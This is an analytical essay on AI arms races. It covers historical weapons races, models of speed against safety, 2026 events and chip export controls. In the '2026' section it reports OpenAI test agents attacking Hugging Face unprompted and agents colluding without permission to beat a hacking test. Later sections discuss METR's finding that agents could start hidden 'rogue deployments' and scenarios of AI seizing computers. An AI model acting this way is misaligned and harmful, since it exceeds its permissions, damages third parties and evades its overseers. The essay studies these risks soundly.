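The history of biological weapons shows the risk of relying on a rival's promise. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and Britain in signing a treaty that banned such weapons. The treaty had no inspections. They would have been difficult because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons, and many officials thought biological weapons had too little military value to justify intrusive inspections.

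The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s it used a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to hide much of the work, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but American officials suspected the truth. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

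The Soviet Union gained a large lead in biological weapons because the United States had stopped developing them. But it isn't clear that racing would have protected Americans. A larger American stock of anthrax couldn't have treated people infected with Soviet smallpox, while vaccines and early detection might have saved many lives. And the United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation. It also isn't clear that the Soviet Union became safer, since the only people its programme is known to have killed were Soviet citizens.

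Satellites made the 1972 US-Soviet missile agreements much easier to trust, because each side could count the other's launchers from space. Satellite images can't show what a data centre is computing, just as they can't show whether a vaccine factory is making biological weapons, so an agreement to slow AI research would need some other means of checking.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have also studied arms races statistically, because it is easy to choose individual cases that suit an argument. Most of their studies take a list of disputes in which states threatened or used force, and compare how often disputes became wars when an arms race came first and when it did not.

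Michael Wallace (1979) measured arms races by multiplying the growth rates of the two sides' military spending, so that his index would be high only when both were arming quickly. He found that disputes following an arms race almost always became wars. Paul Diehl (1983) couldn't reproduce this result. He objected that Wallace's method might count a buildup by only one side as a race, and that it split each world war into many separate cases. In Diehl's own data, the difference between disputes with and without a race was small enough to be due to chance.

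Susan Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested the different measures of arms races on the different lists of disputes. The link with war was positive and statistically significant whichever measure and list she used, and removing the disputed cases from the world wars made little difference. *Simple tests for arms races war* (2025) compares the results of all three and adds a test on newer data about rival states.

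| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| *Simple tests for arms races war* | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

The last two rows suggest that war is roughly three times as likely after an arms race. But about three-quarters of the disputes that followed a race ended without war, and more than half of the wars in Sample's data began without a prior race.

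These figures can't show that the races caused the wars, because states arm when they already expect to fight. Suppose that there are 100 dangerous disputes, 30% of which become wars, and 400 mild ones, 5% of which do. Suppose also that arms races have no effect, but that states race before 60% of the dangerous disputes and only 10% of the mild ones. Races would then precede 60 dangerous and 40 mild disputes, and 18 + 2 = 20 of these 100 (20%) would become wars. Of the 400 disputes without a race, 12 + 18 = 30 (7.5%) would become wars. These rates almost exactly match the pattern in the real data.

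Some evidence suggests that states do choose when to race in this way. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) found that races are most likely when the stakes and the uncertainty are both high, as in rivalries over territory or soon after a new leader takes power. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) asked researchers to test whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

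Starting from a list of disputes can also hide evidence in favour of arming, because it leaves out any arms race that frightened both sides enough to prevent a dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore identified arms races among rival states between 1816 and 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. A further model, meant to account for hostility that might explain both the races and the wars, showed no evidence that races had a deterrent effect.

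This is the best statistical evidence against the idea that racing keeps the peace, though researchers can't fully measure how hostile two governments were. It also doesn't rule out the case for a compute lead, because these studies measure whether both sides were building up, and a race that one side wins easily may be safer than a close one.

### Did strength win the Cold War?

Supporters of military strength can point out that the Soviet Union never attacked the United States or its NATO allies. They attribute this to American power, and many also credit Reagan's buildup with ending the Cold War. They argue that the weaker Soviet economy couldn't match American spending and technology, so Gorbachev had to make concessions. The historian John Lewis Gaddis gives Reagan's strategy considerable credit.

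Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat who wrote a history of the period, thought that Gorbachev's new ideas about security mattered much more than American pressure. CIA estimates show that Soviet military spending grew only slowly in the early 1980s, when it should have risen sharply if Reagan had forced the Soviet Union to spend itself into exhaustion. Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet documents on missile defence, found that Soviet experts expected fairly cheap countermeasures to defeat the American shield. The Soviet economy was also in serious trouble for other reasons, including inefficient industry and a steep fall in oil prices in 1986. American competition may have made these problems harder to ignore without being their main cause.

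The buildup also carried risks while it lasted, and a race that ends well may still have come close to disaster. *Racing Towards Risk* (2025), a report on nuclear competition by the UN research institute UNIDIR, includes inadvertent use among the dangers. In September 1983, when tensions were high, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

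Deterrence also gives Zuckerberg's rule less support than it needs, because a country can deter an attack without having more weapons than its rival. The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal nuclear forces from the 1970s, and neither attacked the other. Although some people believe American nuclear superiority made Khrushchev back down over Cuba, six of Kennedy's senior advisers wrote in 1982 that it hadn't been a critical factor, and gave more weight to America's conventional forces in the region.

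Newer statistics offer modest support for the idea that military strength reduces conflict. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) used data on 161 countries over 75 years. They found that higher military spending didn't raise the risk of conflict in the short run, and that a 12% increase was followed by a 2% lower risk ten years later. Countries were in conflict in about 26% of the years studied, so this relative fall amounts to about half a percentage point.

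Most of this benefit came from fewer internal conflicts with rebels and other armed groups. When Benmelech and Monteiro looked separately at wars between states, they found no discernible effect. Their results for pairs of countries were more encouraging only when they also counted indirect conflicts, such as one country arming the other's enemies. More spending went with less conflict in democracies and slightly more conflict in autocracies. Superior force therefore seems to work better against groups that can't match it than against other states, which fits with the case for a compute lead being stronger against criminals than against China.

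### How compute differs from weapons

Governments ordered every battleship and nuclear missile in these races, so they could also stop ordering them. Private companies buy most AI chips with their own money, and they compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals. Private interests were powerful in the naval race too, and Bönker describes how shipbuilders, political parties and newspapers made cuts difficult in both countries. But Krupp, which made guns and armour for the German fleet, couldn't choose to double the fleet the way an AI company can choose to double its stock of chips.

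Chips also earn money in peacetime. A battleship mostly used up tax revenue, and Germany fell behind partly because it couldn't raise enough. A data centre can pay for itself by serving customers, so the expense may not discourage a country that is behind today as it did Germany. On the other hand, a country that buys chips isn't necessarily preparing for a conflict, and its spending won't be wasted if the conflict never comes.

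Katzke and Futerman argue that countries could agree to ban projects to build superintelligence and keep other AI, because such projects would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the economy. Their argument was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because the same AI models that write software for paying customers also help companies develop the next models.

A lead in compute also goes out of date much faster than a lead in ships. If Britain had stopped building in 1914 and Germany had added four ships a year, Germany would have needed nearly five years to go from 26 ships to Britain's 45. If a rival doubles its compute every year while the leader stops buying, a lead of the same ratio disappears in less than ten months, and a nine-to-one lead in a little over three years. New technology could reduce even a naval lead. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*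 in 1906, one reference book rated the ship as equal to two or three ordinary battleships. This made Britain's many older ships count for much less, so Germany could start again from a smaller disadvantage.

Winning once is therefore not enough to stay ahead. This might make losing less frightening, because a country that has fallen behind can still hope to catch up, whereas Germany's leaders in 1914 thought they could not. Losing would be much more frightening if the leading country's AI had begun to improve itself too quickly for anyone else to catch up.

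The largest difference between AI and the weapons of earlier arms races is that AI may act on its own. Rendall and colleagues regard two dangers of an AI race, being overtaken and ending up at war, as familiar from earlier races, and a third, losing control of the AI, as new. Nuclear weapons could explode by accident, but they couldn't pursue goals or resist being switched off. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it, so the greater the military advantage an AI offered, the more dangerous it would be to build it without being able to control it.

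## Does racing leave AI less safe, and could more computing power contain an AI out of control?

A developer that spends an extra six months testing an AI system may make it safer, but a rival may use that time to get ahead. Economists and philosophers have built several simple models of this choice. In most of them, competitors take more risk than they would if they could agree on a common pace. The models differ on whether a large enough danger would make the competitors stop.

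### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that much later work starts from, and published it in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

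score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works properly with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a rival's safe success depends on the enmity between the teams, *e*. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

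Suppose that the teams can see one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to make its AI less safe than the leader's by slightly more than Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. If it let the leader win, it would get *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

*s* = Δ/*e*

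The leader adopts as much safety as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40%.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does knowing more about everyone's capabilities. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

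| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would change the result. With only one opponent, it already has an even chance of winning, so it prefers to win safely. Teams that can see a close race know exactly when cutting safety a little would decide it. But full openness can be safer than each team knowing only about itself if, for example, enmity is low and capability matters little.

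### Would a greater danger end the race?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and never react to one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm racing at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

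Whether the firms race depends on how the risk compares with the growth they would give up by slowing down. Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms slow to the speed of safety research, each gives up about 5 percentage points of growth a year, while a firm that slows down alone gives up about 10.

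If racing carries less than a 5% risk of disaster a year, racing is the only stable outcome. If the risk is above 10%, a firm gains by slowing down, at least for a while, even if its rival never does. Between 5% and 10%, the firms may both race or both slow down. Both would be better off if they both slowed down, but neither gains by slowing down first.

In that middle range, the threat of going back to racing can keep both firms at the slower pace, but only if each can quickly tell when the other speeds up. If firms improve their models in private for long enough before releasing them, one that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds, and both may go back to racing. Openness therefore makes the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model safer, whereas it usually makes the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model less safe. The newer result seems more relevant to companies and governments,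 because they can respond to one another for years.

Faster safety research also helps, since a firm then gives up less by keeping to a safe pace. But Fudenberg and Koh find that even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race. They count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and firms that also cared about everybody else's losses would slow down more readily.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that competitors already racing to build human-level AI can rationally deploy a system even when they expect to lose by it. If a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally, each side faces the same loss whether it or its rival deploys first. The choice then depends only on the prize for being first. Tan calls these conditions a "suicide region".

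For example, suppose that whoever deploys first has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that does 1,000 in harm to each side. The expected value of going first is 80 − 200 = −120, and that of letting the rival go first is −200. Both are terrible, but going first is better by 80. It would still be better by 80 if the catastrophe did 10,000 in harm to each side.

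The cancellation depends on the catastrophe being equally likely whoever goes first. If the rival were more careful and had only a 15% chance of causing one, going first would add 5 percentage points of risk. Any catastrophe whose harm exceeded 1,600 would then be a reason to let the rival win. Waiting is also much more attractive if the rival might wait too, because then nobody suffers the loss. Tan's result therefore applies best to two sides that are equally reckless and each certain that the other won't stop.

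Tan proposes making developers legally liable for the harm they cause and having the winner share the prize with the loser. Tan doubts that a smaller disaster would act as a warning, because the prize for winning would be just as large afterward.

### How much slower would be safe?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares how fast AI advances when laboratories race and when they cooperate. In its main scenario, three racing laboratories each spend half their compute on making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from an AI that automates the engineering work in AI research to one that surpasses top human scientists in every field. Under the common rule that would be best for all three together, the same progress would take 69 months.

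The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from an AI Futures Project scenario, so these numbers don't measure how dangerous AI is and are more useful for comparing policies. If every laboratory raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the risk would fall only to 54%.

The common rule is also much stricter than it sounds, because it would nearly stop work on more capable models, though safety research and services for customers would continue. In Gan's scenario, the laboratories' compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory that halves the share of compute it uses for capability research arrives only four months later. By the same formula, extending 18 months to 69 requires cutting that share from a half to less than a thousandth.

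Gan finds that the wish to arrive first explains most of the extra speed. Each laboratory also ignores the danger to the others. If one laboratory adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway, so this achieves much less than a rule for everyone. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but doesn't limit the pace of research, to have little effect on speed.

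One result supports the openness that Zuckerberg favours. If every laboratory published all its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would choose the slow pace. But real laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### The case for racing, taken at its word

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the same premises used to support it, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that a country would then have to avoid three dangers to win. The first is war, since a rival that expects to be dominated has a reason to attack.

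The second danger is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage is one that rivals can't overcome by catching up, so gaining it would probably require AI to improve extremely fast. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop ways of controlling each new system, and methods that worked on the last one may fail on the next. A close race makes this worse, because each country moves people and compute from safety research to making AI more capable.

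The third danger remains even if the AI does exactly what its owners want. A company, official or agency that controlled a machine able to defeat any army could also use it at home, for example to stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman conclude that if the United States won the race, it could destroy the liberal democracy that winning was supposed to protect, especially if the project had been too secret and hurried for voters to oversee.

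They admit that these dangers don't by themselves make restraint rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of disaster if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse that decision, so the choice depends heavily on whether each country can check what the other is doing.

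Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will hold back too.

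Supporters of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* starts with their model and changes it in two steps.

| What one country gets | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
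| After doubting that a winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first change covers several dangers, including war, misuse and loss of control. The second reflects doubts that a winner could get far enough ahead to dominate a rival that could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Only the order of the numbers matters.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say in their paper that racing no longer dominates after these changes. But in the last row, a country still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They also rely on cooperation having benefits of its own, such as shared safety research, and on one country's choice affecting the other's.

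Suppose a rival would hold back 70% of the time if the United States did, but only 20% of the time if the United States raced. With the numbers in the last row, holding back is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they don't think any country is certain to do so.

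### When a pause serves both countries

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a loss of control must be before two self-interested countries both prefer a moratorium. Let Δ be the leader's advantage and *σ* the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

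*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/*σ*))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and no longer stands for enmity. With Δ and *σ* both 0.1, *P* is 73%. Pausing makes a country's AI completely safe. Racing has a safety level of 0.85, so a racing winner has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. But racing against a country that pauses multiplies the odds of winning by *e*^(0.15/0.1), or about 4.5. The leader wins about 92% of the time if it alone races and 38% if it alone pauses.

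Let *C* be the harm to each country from losing control of the AI, on a scale where winning the race safely is worth 1. Suppose losing the race safely is worth 0. When *C* is 3, the paper's formulas give these payoffs.

| | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Only the leader races | 0.37 | −0.34 |
| Only the follower races | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.17 | −0.22 |

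If both pause, neither gains by starting to race. The leader's payoff would fall from 0.73 to 0.37 and the follower's from 0.27 to 0.25. But if both race, neither gains by pausing alone. This is a trust dilemma, and a much harder one than Katzke and Futerman's. The follower should pause only if it is at least 86% sure that the leader will.

With these settings, a moratorium can last once *C* is above about 2.8, because the follower then no longer gains by cheating. Above about 4.3, a moratorium is the only stable outcome, because the leader would rather pause even if the follower raced, and the follower would then pause too. If *C* is 1, both countries race. So a government will race if it thinks losing control would be about as bad as losing the contest, but it should be willing to stop if it thinks losing control could mean human extinction.

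Governments act on how harmful they believe a loss of control over AI would be, and Roussel and colleagues think this perceived harm has been rising since 2023. They cite public warnings by researchers, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. None of this shows that leaders in Washington or Beijing consider a loss of control several times worse than losing the race.

Their moratorium is also limited. A country that pauses can still win, so the choice is more like one between careful and reckless development than one about a permanent ban. The 15% risk is their reading of surveys of AI researchers. They don't address how to check that the other side has paused.

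### Could a large lead pay for caution?

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic argue that a country far enough ahead can be careful, and the models partly support them. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety rises in step with its lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if Δ grows from 0.1 to 0.3 and *C* is 1, the leader then prefers to pause even though the follower races. The follower wins only 18% of the time, so the chance of losing control of AI falls to 2.7%, compared with 15% when both race.

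This is the best argument that a lead makes AI safer, but it assumes the leading country acts as a single decision-maker. American companies also race one another, so to use a national lead for testing, they would need an agreement among themselves or a government that could impose one.

In the models, Δ is also a lead in ability, and America's lead in ability is far smaller than its lead in chips. Running research at full speed to extend the lead in ability would use up some of the time that lead was supposed to provide.

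The leader must also be willing to use its lead to work on safety. Zuckerberg concedes in Meta's essay that American laboratories may sometimes get more than a few months ahead, and that taking more time could then produce safer solutions. But he expects rivals to copy most innovations within months. A company that sees its lead as that fragile is unlikely to feel it can take the extra time.

Some supporters of racing say extra time is worth little, because researchers can't learn to control powerful AI until they have some to study. Amodei accepts a version of this argument and thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong, which makes extra time valuable.

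If development is twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of testing for danger, and a test does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails it. Laws, treaties and public debate are even harder to speed up than research.

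### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. The research institute METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had mentioned only one or two. Around 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission to try to get past a standard test of hacking ability.

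Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the attack only about a week after it happened. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the incident alarmed Amodei because he thinks a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

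The incident doesn't prove that racing made OpenAI careless, because we can't know whether it would have happened if OpenAI had moved more slowly. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. These incidents show that companies are building agents faster than they are learning to predict what those agents will do, as one would expect from the race models.

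OpenAI's next steps are evidence against the most pessimistic models of racing. OpenAI says it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its security, monitoring and safety training. In August it also paused some work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking abilities it considered potentially critical. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI was therefore willing to give its closest competitor an advantage while both companies were preparing to go public.

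The delay was short, however. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI kept the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not meet its standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended.

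Shelving a model is a bigger sacrifice than delaying one by a few weeks. Tan expected that smaller disasters wouldn't slow a race, but OpenAI did slow down after one, at least briefly. However, each decision concerned one model at one company, and research continued elsewhere. A company can also hold back a release and still use the model, or what it learned from making it, to build the next one.

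Meanwhile, AI research seems to be speeding up. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that they would automate AI research. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of a substantial acceleration.

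METR later assessed Anthropic again, this time with access to internal data. In November it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. Unless safety research has sped up as much, Anthropic now has less time to study each advance than it had a year earlier.

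Outsiders also know less than they need to. Before publishing the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can't see one another's internal progress.

### Could more chips outweigh a better algorithm?

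If racing makes a loss of control more likely, supporters of a compute lead need a reason to think the lead would also help people survive one. Zuckerberg, who wants people to direct most of the world's compute, suggests that an AI improving its own efficiency might get at least 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power.

A short calculation shows how large the people's share would have to be. Suppose that the AI controls a share *f* of all compute and uses it *E* times as efficiently as everyone else. It has as much effective compute as everyone else together when

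*f* × *E* = 1 − *f*, so *f* = 1/(1 + *E*)

If *E* is 100, *f* is just under 1%. An AI with a tenth of the world's compute would have 11 times as much effective compute as the people directing the other nine-tenths.

Building more data centres doesn't change this if the shares stay the same. If the world had ten times as many chips and the AI still ran on a tenth of them, its advantage would still be 11 to 1. People could keep the AI's share below 1%, but Zuckerberg says that any laboratory that doesn't give such systems substantial compute will fall behind. The race therefore pushes the AI's share up, while his safeguard works only if that share stays very small.

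Quantity can still win if efficiency spreads. Once people can use the AI's methods on their own chips, nine-tenths of the compute again outweighs one-tenth. Suppose that the AI's efficiency doubles every month and everyone else gets each improvement *d* months late. The AI is then 2^*d* times as efficient as they are, and people with nine times its compute stay ahead only if

2^*d* < 9

which means a delay of less than about 3.2 months. Zuckerberg's observation that companies copy innovations within months is some comfort here. But companies copy from published papers, products and one another's staff, and an AI outside human control might have no reason to share what it discovered.

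Meta's simplest answer to this danger is that several laboratories might develop self-improving AI at about the same time, so their systems could check one another. Even Zuckerberg doubts this, because he sees no clear way to count on such systems being benevolent. If they weren't, people might be caught in a contest between machines.

The hundredfold gain is hypothetical, and effective compute isn't the same as power. An AI with brilliant algorithms would still have to wait for laboratory experiments, factories and deliveries. Further improvements might also become hard to find. These delays could give people time to act, though they would equally slow defenders who needed to build something.

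The AI might also spread beyond the computers it started on. In Amodei's scenario, a group of agents takes over machines across the internet. Each machine they captured would increase their computing power and reduce everyone else's, so defenders couldn't assume they would keep control of the chips they owned.

Compute is more useful before anything goes wrong. A company with plenty of it can choose to use more of it for safety research and for monitoring its agents. OpenAI added more of this monitoring after the Hugging Face attack.

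### Can defenders trust their own AI?

People can't direct billions of chips by hand, so most of the defenders' compute would run other AI systems. Those systems can help. Zuckerberg points out in Meta's essay that companies responding to security incidents, including Hugging Face, have used widely available open models to repair weaknesses. People can check the repair of a known weakness, but defending against an AI more capable than any person would mean relying on work that people might not understand.

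METR examined the most capable models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using information that the companies don't publish. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs on its own without people knowing. This conclusion is tentative, and METR didn't find that agents could take over a company. But if an AI got out of control, these companies' AI would have to do much of the defending against it.

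Zuckerberg expects personal agents to solve this problem. He argues that billions of people will adopt such agents only if they can trust them, so widespread adoption would mean that companies had made AI serve people's interests. But adoption is weaker evidence than he suggests, because people can learn from experience whether an agent orders the right groceries, but not how it would behave with far greater abilities and a chance to act against them. According to Fortune, an unreleased model also played a key part in the Hugging Face attack, and customers couldn't have noticed its faults because they had never used it.

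More compute lets defenders run more systems to check one another, but running more copies of one model doesn't make those copies any more independent. If each of ten independent systems had a 10% chance of missing a threat, all ten would miss it only once in 10 billion cases. But ten copies of one model may have the same blind spot, and then all ten could miss the threat 10% of the time.

Zuckerberg wants many laboratories whose models have different values, which would help if the models failed in different ways. But laboratories that copy one another's innovations within months may also copy one another's weaknesses.

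## Can control over chips secure a lead without a race?

People may not be able to rely on their own AI to contain one that has escaped. But an escaped AI needs chips to run on, and a rival state needs them to run its own AI, so governments might deal with both by controlling who gets chips and how they use them.

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the main argument for control over chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Chips are easier to govern than the data and algorithms AI developers also need, which anyone can copy once they leak. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and officials can count the chips each buyer has. There are also very few suppliers. AI Futures Project points out that only one company, ASML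 in the Netherlands, has ever made the machines that print the most advanced chips.

A government could use its control over chips to win a race, slow it down or stop it. CSIS describes a strategy for winning, in which the United States restricts China's supply of chips while helping its own industry grow. The same government could instead limit how much compute any company spends on making models more capable, or ban the largest training runs. The security dilemma arises here too, because all of these plans start with knowing where the chips are, so a rival may find it hard to tell which plan it faces.

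Sastry and colleagues also warn that this kind of control could invade people's privacy or give too much power to whoever runs it, so they would apply it only to industrial-scale computing. The controls would therefore miss most criminals, who can do a lot with a downloaded model and a few rented chips.

### How export controls work, and how they leak

Since October 2022, sending advanced AI chips to China has required a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The restrictions also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology. Chinese companies have got round the restrictions by smuggling chips, ordering them through companies that hide the real customer, and renting them in other countries.

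Smuggling is possible because a seller may not know where a chip goes after it leaves the warehouse. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. One method is to time a signal's round trip between the chip and a trusted computer. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. This method would detect a smuggled chip only after it had been moved.

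Renting was harder to stop because the chips never had to enter China. A Chinese company could train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The Commerce Department addressed this in November 2026 with a rule that BIS (2026) described as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

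The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials think chips are being diverted through those countries. American companies operating there can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the sale. Factories that make chips for designers without official approval must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise.

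### Do the controls widen the gap?

The controls have affected China's stock of chips much more than the quality of its models. China has about a ninth of America's compute, but its best models are less than a year behind. AI Futures Project expects SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028 because it can't buy ASML's best machines.

The November rule is too recent for its effects to be measured. But The Business Times reported that month, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected to make major releases half as often, a year or more apart, if it lost all access to overseas chips. This estimate came from unnamed sources, and a company hurt by a rule may exaggerate the harm. If it is accurate, one of China's best models has depended heavily on rented American chips.

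Critics reply that controls give China a reason to build a chip industry that nobody can cut off. China has spent heavily on one, although it began years before the main restrictions. Whether this defeats the purpose of the controls depends on how quickly the industry grows. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, puts the American advantage in computing power at about 10 to 1 and growing. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he thinks export control decisions could move the ratio anywhere from 30 to 1 down to 1.7 to 1.

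Suppose that free sales would take the ratio to 1.7 at once, while controls hold it at 9 but spur China to build. If American compute then grew 2.5-fold a year and China's grew fourfold, the number of years before the ratio fell from 9 to 1.7 would be

ln(9/1.7) / ln(4/2.5) ≈ 3.5

So even controls that badly backfired would have kept China further behind for three and a half years. That delay matters a lot to someone who expects transformative AI by 2028, but much less to someone who expects the contest to last decades, because by then China would have its own supply and the United States would have lost its means of influence.

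Alexander also compares chip controls with the cost of safety rules, which he puts at 1–2% of the cost of training, according to Strange Loop Canon. If research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate suggests, giving up 2% of compute slows research by about 1%. If America's compute fell from 30 times China's to 1.7 times, its research speed would fall from about 5.5 times China's to 1.3 times. Politicians who oppose safety rules because of China but support selling it chips would therefore give up more of the lead than they protect.

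### Spending the lead on slower research

If chips can keep the United States ahead, it may be able to slow some of its research. Parrack calls this pacing and defines it as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. The idea had support inside the industry before any chief executive took it up. According to Lifland and colleagues, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

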